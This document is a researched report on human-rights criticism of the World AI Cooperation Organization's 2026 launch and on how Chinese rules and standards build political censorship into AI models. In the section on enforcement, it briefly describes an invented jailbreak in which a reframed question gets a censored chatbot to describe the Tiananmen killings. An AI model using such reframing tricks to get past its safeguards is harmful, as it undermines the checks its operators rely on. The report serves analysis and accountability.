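# Human-rights criticism of the World AI Cooperation Organization at its launch

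## The founding of WAICO and the group that criticized it

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and China and 28 other states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) and take part in governing it worldwide, with most of its practical work aimed at developing countries. In August, Human Rights in China (HRIC), a non-governmental group based in New York, published a critical account of the launch. Chinese rules require AI companies to keep politically forbidden material out of their systems' output, and HRIC asked whether China's growing role in international governance could make that practice look normal in other countries. ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression group based in London,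 raised a similar concern.

### From proposal to signature

The idea goes back to October 2023, when Chinese president Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that created no institution. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, interprets two of those principles as groundwork for WAICO in its briefing *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. One is respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the other is the development of AI as a global public good under the United Nations (UN), so that poorer countries do not fall further behind. The 2023 text also supported talks within the UN about an international institution for AI.

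Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal for a separate organization on 26 July 2025 at the opening of that year's World AI Conference, as China Daily reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The conference is an annual event in Shanghai that combines a trade fair with a meeting of governments. Xi took up the plan on 1 November 2025 at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Gyeongju, South Korea. By 17 June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The treaty was signed less than a year after Li's speech. No country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, as TNW noted in *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, drawing on Reuters.

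China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official account of the ceremony, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Pakistan and Laos sent deputy prime ministers who also serve as foreign ministers. Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who runs its ministry for AI, Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the presidential office. Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil and appears in the ceremony photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

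UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended, which gave the event standing, though WAICO is not a UN agency. The ministry describes it as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that it is outside the UN system.

Xi announced the new body the next day, 17 July, when he opened the 2026 conference, so some accounts, including HRIC's, date the launch to the 17th. He called WAICO a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South (developing countries), according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Guterres told the same audience that WAICO was a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. The word "first" in Xinhua's headline needs qualifying, because governments had already set up the Global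 Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020, hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. WAICO differs from that partnership in resting on a treaty rather than a political understanding, and in having its own council and secretariat.

### Members, absentees and ratification

Eight more states signed within about two weeks, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July, and that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed on 31 July. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and diplomats posted in Beijing signed for the rest. The table follows the list that SESEC compiled in August, which puts Russia under Asia.

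| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia, with Russia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
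| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said on 9 November that the total had reached 38. He called all 38 states founding members, so the title extends to those that signed after the ceremony. He did not name the newcomer in the remarks Yicai published in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

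The August list includes no European Union state and no member of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies to which the United States, Britain and Japan belong. South Korea and Australia are also absent. Countries outside the West are missing too. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not signed, although they belong with China, Russia and Brazil to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Nor had Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Nigeria, Mexico or Argentina. In Southeast Asia, where China has courted governments with AI training and advice, seven of the eleven members of the regional association ASEAN joined. Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand and Timor-Leste did not, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference.

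Attendance was much wider than membership. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations came to the conference. That figure combines states and organizations, so it can't give an exact ratio of attendees to members, but many governments that came to Shanghai were not willing, or not yet willing, to sign.

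According to SESEC, a Chinese exchange centre for science and technology estimates that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. China alone has about 1.4 billion of those people. AI capability is uneven across the membership, and most of the other members have little. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

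The political make-up of WAICO's membership matters for a debate about censorship. Its members include one-party states, such as China, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam, and countries with competitive elections, such as Brazil, Senegal and South Africa. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia joined WAICO while remaining in the OECD-hosted partnership, which commits its members to human rights and democratic values.

Signing a treaty that calls for ratification does not usually bind a state to it. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement on establishing World AI* (2026), and Guo said that China was the first to do so. Soon afterwards, Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the agreement, and the Russian foreign ministry is to notify the Chinese government, as Kazakov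 reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

WAICO was still taking shape at the end of the year. According to SESEC, its leadership was unsettled in August. In November, Guo described ratification as a sign of China's commitment to setting up the organization, and spoke of bringing it into operation as a future step. Critics and supporters have so far had a treaty text, a membership list and speeches to argue over, but almost nothing the organization has done.

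### Human Rights in China

Chinese students and scientists living abroad founded HRIC in March 1989, about three months before the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square on 4 June. The crackdown still shapes the group's work, and the killings remain among the most heavily censored subjects in China. HRIC documents abuses, supports activists and submits material to UN human-rights bodies.

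HRIC relies on grants and donations. Its past funders include the National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation that the US Congress finances and that Beijing regards as an instrument of American policy. This funding may be relevant when weighing HRIC's judgments about China's motives, but it has less bearing on the group's factual claims about AI models, because anyone with access to the same model can ask it the same questions.

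The text comes from the HRIC Digital Rights Report, a monthly series that HRIC describes as a roundup of developments in China's digital rights landscape. The series covers AI, cybersecurity, censorship, the Great Firewall (the system that filters and blocks internet traffic between China and the rest of the world) and digital transnational repression, meaning a government's use of digital tools against its critics abroad. The issue covering July 2026 opens with two short essays, one about AI and WAICO and the other about surveillance and internet filtering inside China. Some twenty news items follow, most of them a sentence or two long. One concerns 718 leaked censorship directives to the video platform LeTV, which the website China Digital Times had published. Another reports the deletion of posts that questioned why a dam in Guangxi had failed a year after a costly safety upgrade.

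The publication is a digest with commentary, not a research paper. The only evidence HRIC gathered itself for the AI essay is a brief trial of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Otherwise HRIC relies on other people's work, chiefly a study of Chinese technical standards and a comparison of ten leading models by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Facebook's owner, Meta. Much of HRIC's case therefore depends on the soundness of those studies. HRIC words the WAICO passage cautiously, writing that China's political norms "may gain wider influence" and putting its main worry as a question.

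### Freedom of expression in international law

HRIC is referring to the right to freedom of expression. Its main treaty basis is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. The article protects the right to hold opinions without interference and the freedom "to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers", through any medium a person chooses. The right therefore covers readers as well as speakers. Someone who asks a chatbot what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989 is seeking information, and a state that orders the company that runs it to withhold the answer interferes with that person's freedom as well as the company's.

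Under the covenant, governments may restrict expression only by law and only where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, reads these grounds narrowly. In a 2011 comment on the article, it wrote that even heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism. A rule against fraud or incitement to violence can pass this test, but a rule that shields a ruling party from criticism is very hard to justify under it, even if a government describes both as safety measures.

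China signed the covenant in October 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound by Article 19 as a treaty obligation. Under the general law of treaties, however, a signatory must not act to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Article 19 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights proclaims the same freedom but is not part of a treaty. Most of WAICO's other members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Russia, are parties to the covenant. If one of them copied Chinese content rules, it would be accountable for them under the covenant's Article 19, whereas China is not.

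### Terms for AI models and their governance

The AI systems in this dispute are mostly language models, programs that produce text in reply to a user's request, called a prompt. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. They then train it further to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely.

People can use a finished model in two main ways. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. With a hosted service, the company keeps the model on machines it controls and offers access through an app, a website or a programming interface. The Chinese company DeepSeek does both, publishing weights and running its own chatbot. The difference matters a great deal for claims about censorship. A company can add filters to a hosted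 service that block a question before it reaches the model or delete an answer as it appears on the screen. The downloaded weights do not include those filters, but they retain behavior the model learned in training. A tester who uses only the app may be unable to distinguish filtering from trained behavior.

A refusal is a model's failure to do what a prompt asks. The model may decline openly, give an evasive reply or suggest another topic. Researchers who count only open statements such as "I cannot help with that" will report lower refusal rates than those who also count evasions, so two rates are comparable only if the counting rules match. A fluent answer that repeats a government's version of events is not a refusal in this sense, so a test of refusals alone will not detect it.

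In multilateral governance, governments negotiate and decide among themselves, as they do in most of the UN, while multistakeholder governance also includes companies, engineers and civil-society groups. The internet's domain name system works largely in the second way, under a non-profit corporation in which governments advise and others share in the decisions. WAICO is a multilateral body whose members are states. That matters to a group like HRIC, which no member government is likely to invite to take part.

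## What Human Rights in China and other groups argued

HRIC's essay on AI runs to six paragraphs and names WAICO only once, in its opening lines. The rest covers Chinese models, Chinese technical standards and chatbots made elsewhere, and the closing question draws on all of it. HRIC does not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes down to four steps:

1. China is gaining influence over the way countries govern AI. HRIC points to WAICO's 29 founding members, to the 5,000 places in AI training and study that China promised developing countries over five years, and to planned cooperation with groupings such as the African Union and the Arab League.
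2. Chinese AI is catching up with American AI, needs foreign suppliers less and is spreading abroad. HRIC cites reports about Kimi K3's benchmark scores and about DeepSeek's work on a chip of its own.
3. Political requirements form part of Chinese models and of China's safety standards for them. HRIC cites a study of those standards and its own trial of Kimi K3, which evaded questions about Xi Jinping and 4 June 1989 but answered one about Donald Trump.
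4. The same norms may therefore gain influence in other countries, until political censorship looks like an ordinary part of AI safety. HRIC gives no example of this happening and raises it as a concern.

HRIC's evidence is strongest on the political requirements inside China, because anyone can read the standards and ask the same chatbot the same questions. That evidence covers what Chinese regulators demand and how a Chinese company's product behaves, but not whether any other government has adopted similar rules.

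The claim about China's influence over governance rests on public facts. China brought 28 other governments into a new organization and offered to train their officials. This gives China an opening to exert that influence, but HRIC does not name a rule, standard or vote that has changed as a result. HRIC also writes, without citing a source, that the Chinese Communist Party seeks to shape the rules for AI worldwide. Xi himself presented WAICO as a way to unite countries in advancing AI governance, according to Xinhua, so that aim is hardly controversial and the dispute is over which rules China would promote.

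HRIC's evidence for the strength and spread of Chinese AI is weaker than it appears. The monthly report mentions that Kimi K3 beat the best American models on certain benchmarks. HRIC's weekly brief of 21 July (HRIC, 2026) also said that the model still trailed the top closed models overall, but the later essay omits this qualification. DeepSeek's chip was still in development, and a news item in the same monthly issue quotes the company's founder admitting to large purchases of restricted chips, which suggests that independence from foreign hardware is some way off. HRIC also writes that Chinese models are "being exported around the globe" but gives no figures for users, downloads or countries.

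Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Bratislava, supports the claim that the models are spreading. She writes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that low cost and permissive licences are making Chinese open models increasingly common internationally.

HRIC also cites the Oversight Board's finding that leading models, including some from outside China, more often refuse to criticize restrictive governments than permissive ones. It argues from this that models can pick up restrictions from the information around them even when no government orders it. If so, censorship can spread without diplomacy. But the finding also weakens the case for treating WAICO, or even Chinese models, as the main way it spreads.

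### The missing link between WAICO and censorship

HRIC cites no act of WAICO, which had not yet taken any. It also cites no clause of the founding agreement, though it could have. Xinhua was summarizing the treaty's aims by 17 July, and Lingua Sinica (2026), a publication that follows Chinese media, traced the agreement's phrase "people-centered approach" to Xi's 2023 initiative. A similar comparison would at least have shown Chinese official language entering an international text.

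HRIC connects the launch to the censorship findings by date. It writes that the launch "came as" Chinese models continued to reflect political restrictions, and that Moonshot AI's new model appeared "simultaneously". HRIC's weekly brief of 21 July helps explain the connection. It had listed the Kimi trial, Xi's training offer, the WAICO launch and the Oversight Board study as separate items under cybersecurity and digital rights, and had passed on the view of analysts in the press that Beijing would use the new body to shape global AI norms. The monthly essay combined these items, added the standards study and drew an overall conclusion. The essay's heading goes further than its text by treating "the Global Expansion of Its AI Control Model" as already under way.

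Whether the argument needs a causal link depends on what HRIC is claiming. Its closing question is about China's "growing global role", which includes models and chips as well as diplomacy. Read this way, WAICO is one sign among several that China has the means and ambition to spread its approach, and the concern would remain even if WAICO never produced a document. Blablová suggests one way this could happen, with norms spreading as countries adopt Chinese infrastructure and models. Critics also can't wait for a long record before warning about a new institution, since its members may have settled their habits by then.

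A reader could just as easily take HRIC to mean that WAICO itself will spread censorship, especially since the essay opens with the launch. To support that claim, HRIC would have to show that WAICO can influence its members' rules, that the rules it promotes treat political speech as a safety risk, and that members adopt them, but it shows none of this. The prediction is also hard to test, because almost any international body "could" normalize the practices of its most powerful member. HRIC does not say how likely it thinks this is or what would change its mind.

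How a model behaves and what rules a government adopts are also separate matters. Kimi can fail to answer a Nairobi student's question about 1989 even if Kenya never adopts a Chinese rule, and Kenya could pass a law against politically sensitive AI output while its citizens use only American chatbots. HRIC's evidence about Kimi bears directly on the student's situation, but HRIC's final question is about governance, and a chatbot's refusals are weak evidence of what a parliament will do.

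The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, had already connected China's domestic controls with its AI diplomacy in a May 2026 essay, and did so more bluntly than HRIC. It argued that China wants the values, institutions and standards that govern AI worldwide to mirror the Party's authoritarian norms at home. It also said China was moving from selling infrastructure, and the technical standards that come with it, towards a broader diplomacy that includes the language of international forums. It treated the WAICO proposal as a sign of China's intentions but noted that the proposal contained little detail.

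Li Qiang had presented the proposal together with a 13-point action plan for global AI governance, which is better evidence about norms than anything in HRIC's essay. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that the plan urges governments to protect privacy and data security but does not address freedom of expression or access to information. This omission does not mean the plan endorses censorship, but the plan is more relevant to HRIC's question than a standard that applies only inside China, because China proposed it to other countries.

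### Why little criticism comes from within China

Human-rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the Chinese public is less content with China's AI policy than it can appear, given that most criticism comes from abroad. The article was published on the legal website Lawfare on 25 June, three weeks before the WAICO signing, and concerns a different negotiation. During Trump's visit to China in May, the two governments had agreed to cooperate on "guardrails" for AI, and Wang wanted American officials to understand whom they would be dealing with.

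Wang starts from a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 percent of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 percent in the United States. Wang accepts that many Chinese users are simply pragmatic and will adopt a useful, cheap tool. But people who object to the state's use of AI run serious risks. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticized facial recognition in the city's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national online ID system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Censors have also suppressed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

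Chinese media and internet users can still discuss scams and job losses, particularly when they frame them as matters of responsible governance. One widely discussed court ruling held that a company could not dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over the job. According to Wang, China lacks independent organizations that could turn such complaints into pressure. Since 2012 the government has crushed independent groups, imprisoned human-rights lawyers and silenced labor activists. Surveillance makes it harder to form new groups because the state can watch people as they try to find one another and communicate.

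These cases show that open criticism of state surveillance is dangerous in China. They cannot show how much of the 69 percent comes from censorship and how much from real enthusiasm, and Wang does not try to estimate this. The argument is useful more narrowly, as a warning to foreign governments not to treat Beijing's stated priorities as the full range of Chinese opinion. The warning applies to WAICO as much as to talks with Washington, since its members will hear about Chinese experience mainly from Chinese officials.

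Wang also writes that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by "AI safety", and HRIC makes much the same point about China's technical standards. This is a reason to read the founding agreement closely. Xinhua lists safety among the treaty's aims, and a Brazilian and a Chinese negotiator could both agree to that aim while understanding it differently. Its inclusion does not prove that the treaty adopts the Chinese meaning.

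The Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, took up Wang's article a week later. In a short statement on 2 July, HRF (2026) urged policymakers to be cautious about any US-China cooperation on AI. It warned them not to mistake the lack of visible opposition in China for consent, or overlook censorship, surveillance and repression to secure an agreement on guardrails. It also pointed to the Chinese rule that AI must uphold "core socialist values", an official list that the Party promotes.

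HRF issued this statement two weeks before the signing and did not mention WAICO, so it was not a reaction to the launch. It also adds little independent evidence because it relies heavily on Wang. HRF had come closer to HRIC's concern in its June newsletter on AI and individual rights, when it warned that more powerful chips could deepen the world's reliance on models developed under Party control and shaped by Party propaganda.

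### Which other groups responded to the launch

ARTICLE 19 appears to be the only other rights group that addressed WAICO directly in the weeks after the signing. Michael Caster, who heads its Global China Program, warned in a short comment in the CEIAS collection on 4 August that WAICO could make China's approach to AI governance seem normal. ARTICLE 19's *China-Africa Cooperation* (2024) had already objected to plans for joint work on cybersecurity, AI and digital norms that China had presented at a summit with African governments, citing risks to free expression and privacy.

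Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and the main Uyghur organizations do not appear to have issued statements on the launch. A remark in an interview or on social media could easily have been missed, but none of these groups made WAICO a prominent cause. Some of them were active on other AI issues. In May, Amnesty International published *Violations in the Shell* (2026), a report on the human-rights costs of generative AI. The same month, Access Now and ARTICLE 19 were among 25 organizations that made a joint submission to the UN's dialogue on AI governance through the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026). The signatories included Data Privacy Brasil and Indonesia's ICT Watch. Brazil and Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement two months later.

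Freedom House, a Washington group that rates political and civil liberties, has said little relevant to WAICO. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the main essay of its annual survey of internet freedom, has one sentence on the concern that AI models can reinforce Chinese and Russian censorship, and does not mention WAICO. The omission is weak evidence of indifference, because the survey covers events only through May 2026.

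Among Tibetan campaigners, Tsering Passang, the London-based founder of the Global Alliance for Tibet & Persecuted Minorities, came closest to responding. *The Geopolitics of AI* (Passang, 2026) discusses Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference but not WAICO. Passang expects governments that depend on Chinese technology and training to stop raising Tibet, the Uyghurs or religious freedom with Beijing, which is a different worry from HRIC's. This could happen even if none of them adopted a Chinese rule on AI and no chatbot refused a question.

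The size of the training offer matters for this argument. Passang reports more than 5,000 training programmes, while HRIC's weekly brief, following the broadcaster CNBC, reports 5,000 places. If HRIC is right, China is offering about 1,000 places a year. Passang estimates that the eligible regions contain nearly two-thirds of the world's states, so an even split would give each country about eight places a year. That is enough to build contacts in a ministry but hardly enough to make a government dependent. Dependence would have to come from infrastructure, loans or the models.

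Hong Kong groups were dealing with more immediate emergencies. Hong Kong Watch (2026) began its summary of July with police raids on independent bookstores, in which officers arrested five people. Hong Kong Watch was also leading a much larger campaign that month against a Chinese law on "ethnic unity", which took effect on 1 July and which critics fear China could use to prosecute people living abroad. HRIC reported that 54 human-rights and diaspora groups had joined Hong Kong Watch in condemning the law. These groups can coordinate quickly when a Chinese measure threatens their own members, but WAICO posed no such immediate threat.

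Money and access may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, Access Now cancelled an event in Zambia after the country's government demanded that it restrict topics and exclude Taiwanese participants. HRIC (2026) quoted Access Now's description of a sector "already under immense financial and political strain". Zambia later became a founding member of WAICO. The cancellation and Zambia's membership have no known connection, but the cancellation shows the pressure a member government can put on the groups most likely to scrutinize the organization.

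The critics also rely on one another to some extent. Besides basing its July statement on Wang's article, HRF funded *The party's AI* (Robin, Attrill and colleagues 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study of Chinese AI and human rights. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch was one of the study's outside reviewers. Such ties are common in a small field and do not make the findings wrong, but they mean that counting the organizations worried about Chinese AI overstates the number of independent assessments.

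## How political requirements enter Chinese AI models

Most of the rules behind HRIC's claim about Chinese models are public, so anyone can trace how they affect the answers users see. A 2023 regulation sets a general duty. Companies must register a service before opening it to the public, and a national standard describes the tests the service should pass.

### The 2023 regulation

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023 with six other bodies, including the police ministry and the economic planning agency. The measures are short and general, and took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to research or to tools that companies use internally.

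War on the Rocks, an American defence and security publication, notes that the central political clause requires models offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values". The twelve official values include patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. These are too broad to test a chatbot against, but the Measures also list prohibited content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image and threats to social stability, as well as terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred.

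Article 9 makes companies responsible for what their models write. In the translation published by the Library of Congress (2023), providers "shall assume responsibility as a producer of online information content". A search company that links to a banned article can point to a separate author, but a chatbot company has no one else to blame. It therefore has good reason to be cautious, since it is held responsible for a forbidden answer, while a needless refusal mostly affects the user.

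Regulators kept the political prohibitions but softened other parts of the text before adopting it. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in July 2023 that the draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard chatbots might never meet. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. Regulators also dropped a clause that would have made providers ask for users' real identities. They added several articles favourable to business, including one that places "equal emphasis on development and security", in the Future of Privacy Forum's translation.

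### Registration before launch

A service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people needs a security assessment and an entry in a government registry before launch. This requirement covers any general-purpose chatbot. China used the registry for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic media such as deepfakes before it wrote rules on generative AI. The Carnegie Endowment described the registry as a reusable tool that helps regulators build expertise from one rule to the next.

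According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies submit their rules for labelling training data, their list of blocked keywords and their set of test questions when they register. Officials also test the model themselves before launch, so a company that passes its own tests may still not get a licence.

Foreign companies face the same procedure. HRIC reports that Apple won approval to launch its AI features in China on condition that it integrate Alibaba's Qwen model and work with Baidu, whose search engine already complies with censorship requirements.

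### The national standard and its 31 risks

The detailed requirements are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. It succeeded a 2024 technical document of the same name, usually cited as TC260-003, from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

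The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, so companies have no direct legal duty to follow it. But according to its introduction, it supports registration and testing, and Bit Wise wrote that the 2024 draft might become binding in practice. About forty organizations drafted the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the police ministry. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, was not one of them.

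One appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Another, offered as a reference method, suggests how many keywords and test questions a company should prepare for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk, at least | Test questions per risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
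| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, danger to health | None | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | None | 20 |

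The company should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The minimums in the table add up to only 2,500, so the company chooses most of the keywords itself. It should also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Two more banks should hold at least 500 questions each, one to test whether the model refuses questions it should refuse and the other to test whether it answers questions it should answer.

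Bit Wise, working from a 2024 draft with the same five groups, concluded from this weighting that political censorship is the standard's bottom line. The keyword counts support that reading, but discrimination gets as many test questions per risk as subversion does, and the group named after socialist values also covers terrorism and pornography, which many countries restrict.

The standard does not mention 1989 or Xi Jinping. Companies have to work out from experience and changing censorship instructions which subjects fall under phrases such as "harming the national image". Bit Wise attributes the monthly updates to the changes in those instructions.

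### One question about 4 June 1989

Companies do not publish their keyword lists or training data, but the standard shows how many obstacles could keep a chatbot from giving a user in Shanghai a straight answer about what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989.

The earliest requirements apply before the model exists. A company must sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and must exclude any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must sample again after collection, with the same limit. An archive devoted to the 1989 protests would fail, while a Taiwanese newspaper in which three of every thousand articles covered the killings would pass. The newspaper would still count as a foreign source, because the standard treats Taiwan and Hong Kong as outside the border. The company must combine foreign material "reasonably" with domestic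 material, and this rule covers much of the uncensored Chinese-language writing about 1989, which comes from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

The company then has to filter all the remaining data using keywords, human checks and classification models, which sort text into categories. The newspaper's three articles would probably be removed at this stage. In the final check under the reference method, people examine at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 percent must be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can contain up to 160 bad items. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data and must find at least 98 percent of it clean. Modern training sets are so large that a good deal of text about 1989 could remain within these limits, so a model may well learn what happened.

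Further training can then teach the model not to say so. Workers called annotators label examples or write model answers, and the standard separates examples that make a model more capable from those that make it "safer". A reviewer must approve every safety example, while the company only has to spot-check the others. For the question from Shanghai, an annotator might write a polite suggestion to change the subject. Bit Wise found that the draft of a companion standard would have made safety examples at least 30 percent of the total. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated a draft titled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*. According to the summary in the translation, "safety" in the draft includes physical safety and disinformation, but also the censorship of content that criticizes Party rule or presents China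 in an unflattering light.

The standard also requires that at least 90 percent of a model's output, before any other processing, be free of all 31 risks. A company whose model falls short therefore has to change the model itself, because filtering its answers isn't enough. If the company later publishes the weights, they include that change. The standard covers only services to the public, so it wouldn't apply to a company that released only weights, but companies such as DeepSeek offer both weights and a public service.

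When the user sends the question, keyword lists and classification models check it before the chatbot answers. Keywords can match unrelated text. The usual Chinese shorthand for the massacre is "six-four", which was also the score when England beat France in the World Cup's third-place match in July. A state broadcaster's video about the game on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had 197,000 likes but only 80 comments, which HRIC took as a clear sign of comment control. A classification model can look at the rest of the sentence, so it is less likely to confuse the two meanings. If the user keeps trying, the company must eventually suspend that user's service, under rules it has announced in advance.

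A second set of filters can block the model's answers as they are output. A reader commenting on Bit Wise's article described how DeepSeek began to answer a sensitive question and then deleted everything it had written. This is a single anecdote, but it is consistent with a hosted service that filters out answers the model can generate. Moving the model onto a phone does not remove the filter if a company runs the service, because the standard requires a security module on the device that checks output against keywords and keeps logs, which the phone must be able to export or upload.

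### The test before launch

The company will also have tested the model on such questions before launch. For general safety, people and software each check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must pass each check. To test refusals, the company draws at least 300 questions from each of the two special banks. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is meant to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it is meant to answer.

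The rules allow 10 percent of a model's answers to be unsafe. This leaves less room to discuss Taiwan or Mao than The Diplomat (2025) suggested when it joked that users could wait for those answers. The allowance covers all 31 risks together, applies before any filter and comes with the separate refusal test. Still, a model could fail every question about 1989 and reach 90 percent overall, so the general pass rate alone does not require models to avoid any one event.

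The refusal test puts more pressure on a company, though its wording seems to favour the user. A model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content. The bank of questions it must answer has to include some about China's history and political system. Taken literally, these rules would require it to answer a neutral question about 4 June 1989. But the company writes both this bank and the bank of questions the model should refuse, so it can move such questions from the first to the second. It has a strong reason to do so, because a forbidden answer is much riskier for it than a refusal. Kimi K3's evasive reply to HRIC is what one would expect given that incentive.

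Because the tests include a bank of questions that models must answer, a company can't pass by having its model refuse everything about Chinese politics. It has to train the model to discuss the subject acceptably. The same rules can therefore lead a model to refuse questions on one subject and give official wording on another. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, treats such "information guidance" as part of China's AI strategy.

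### How strictly the rules apply

Companies may hire an outside agency to run the standard's tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost all run them themselves. The tests consist of simple questions and answers and do not require anyone to try to trick the model. Bit Wise gives an invented example of such a trick, in which a chatbot declines to discuss Tiananmen but describes the killings when the user asks for examples of false foreign reporting. Bit Wise says real Chinese products resist tricks this simple, partly because they usually close a chat after a refusal.

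Some companies may also cheat. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that developers could train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. CSET (2025) likewise found it unclear how far companies would follow the standards while racing to release new models. It also noted that the standards body often delays publication, so outsiders can't always read the rules in force. When CSET published its translation of the draft annotation standard, it had not seen a public copy of the final text, which China had issued in April 2025.

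However, provincial offices of the CAC often expect higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services. It recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and a refusal rate of 97 percent instead of 95. NetEase knows the rules well, since one of its subsidiaries helped draft the final standard, but it also profits when customers think they are strict. Overall, regulators exert little control over training data, which they can hardly inspect, and more over what a chatbot says, which they can test in minutes.

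### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". CSET explains that in English, "safety" refers to protection from accidental harm and "security" to protection from deliberate harm. Its translators used "safety" for most of the 2025 standard because they judged that it deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. The Chinese drafters' own English title uses "security", so readers could easily mistake the two versions for different kinds of document.

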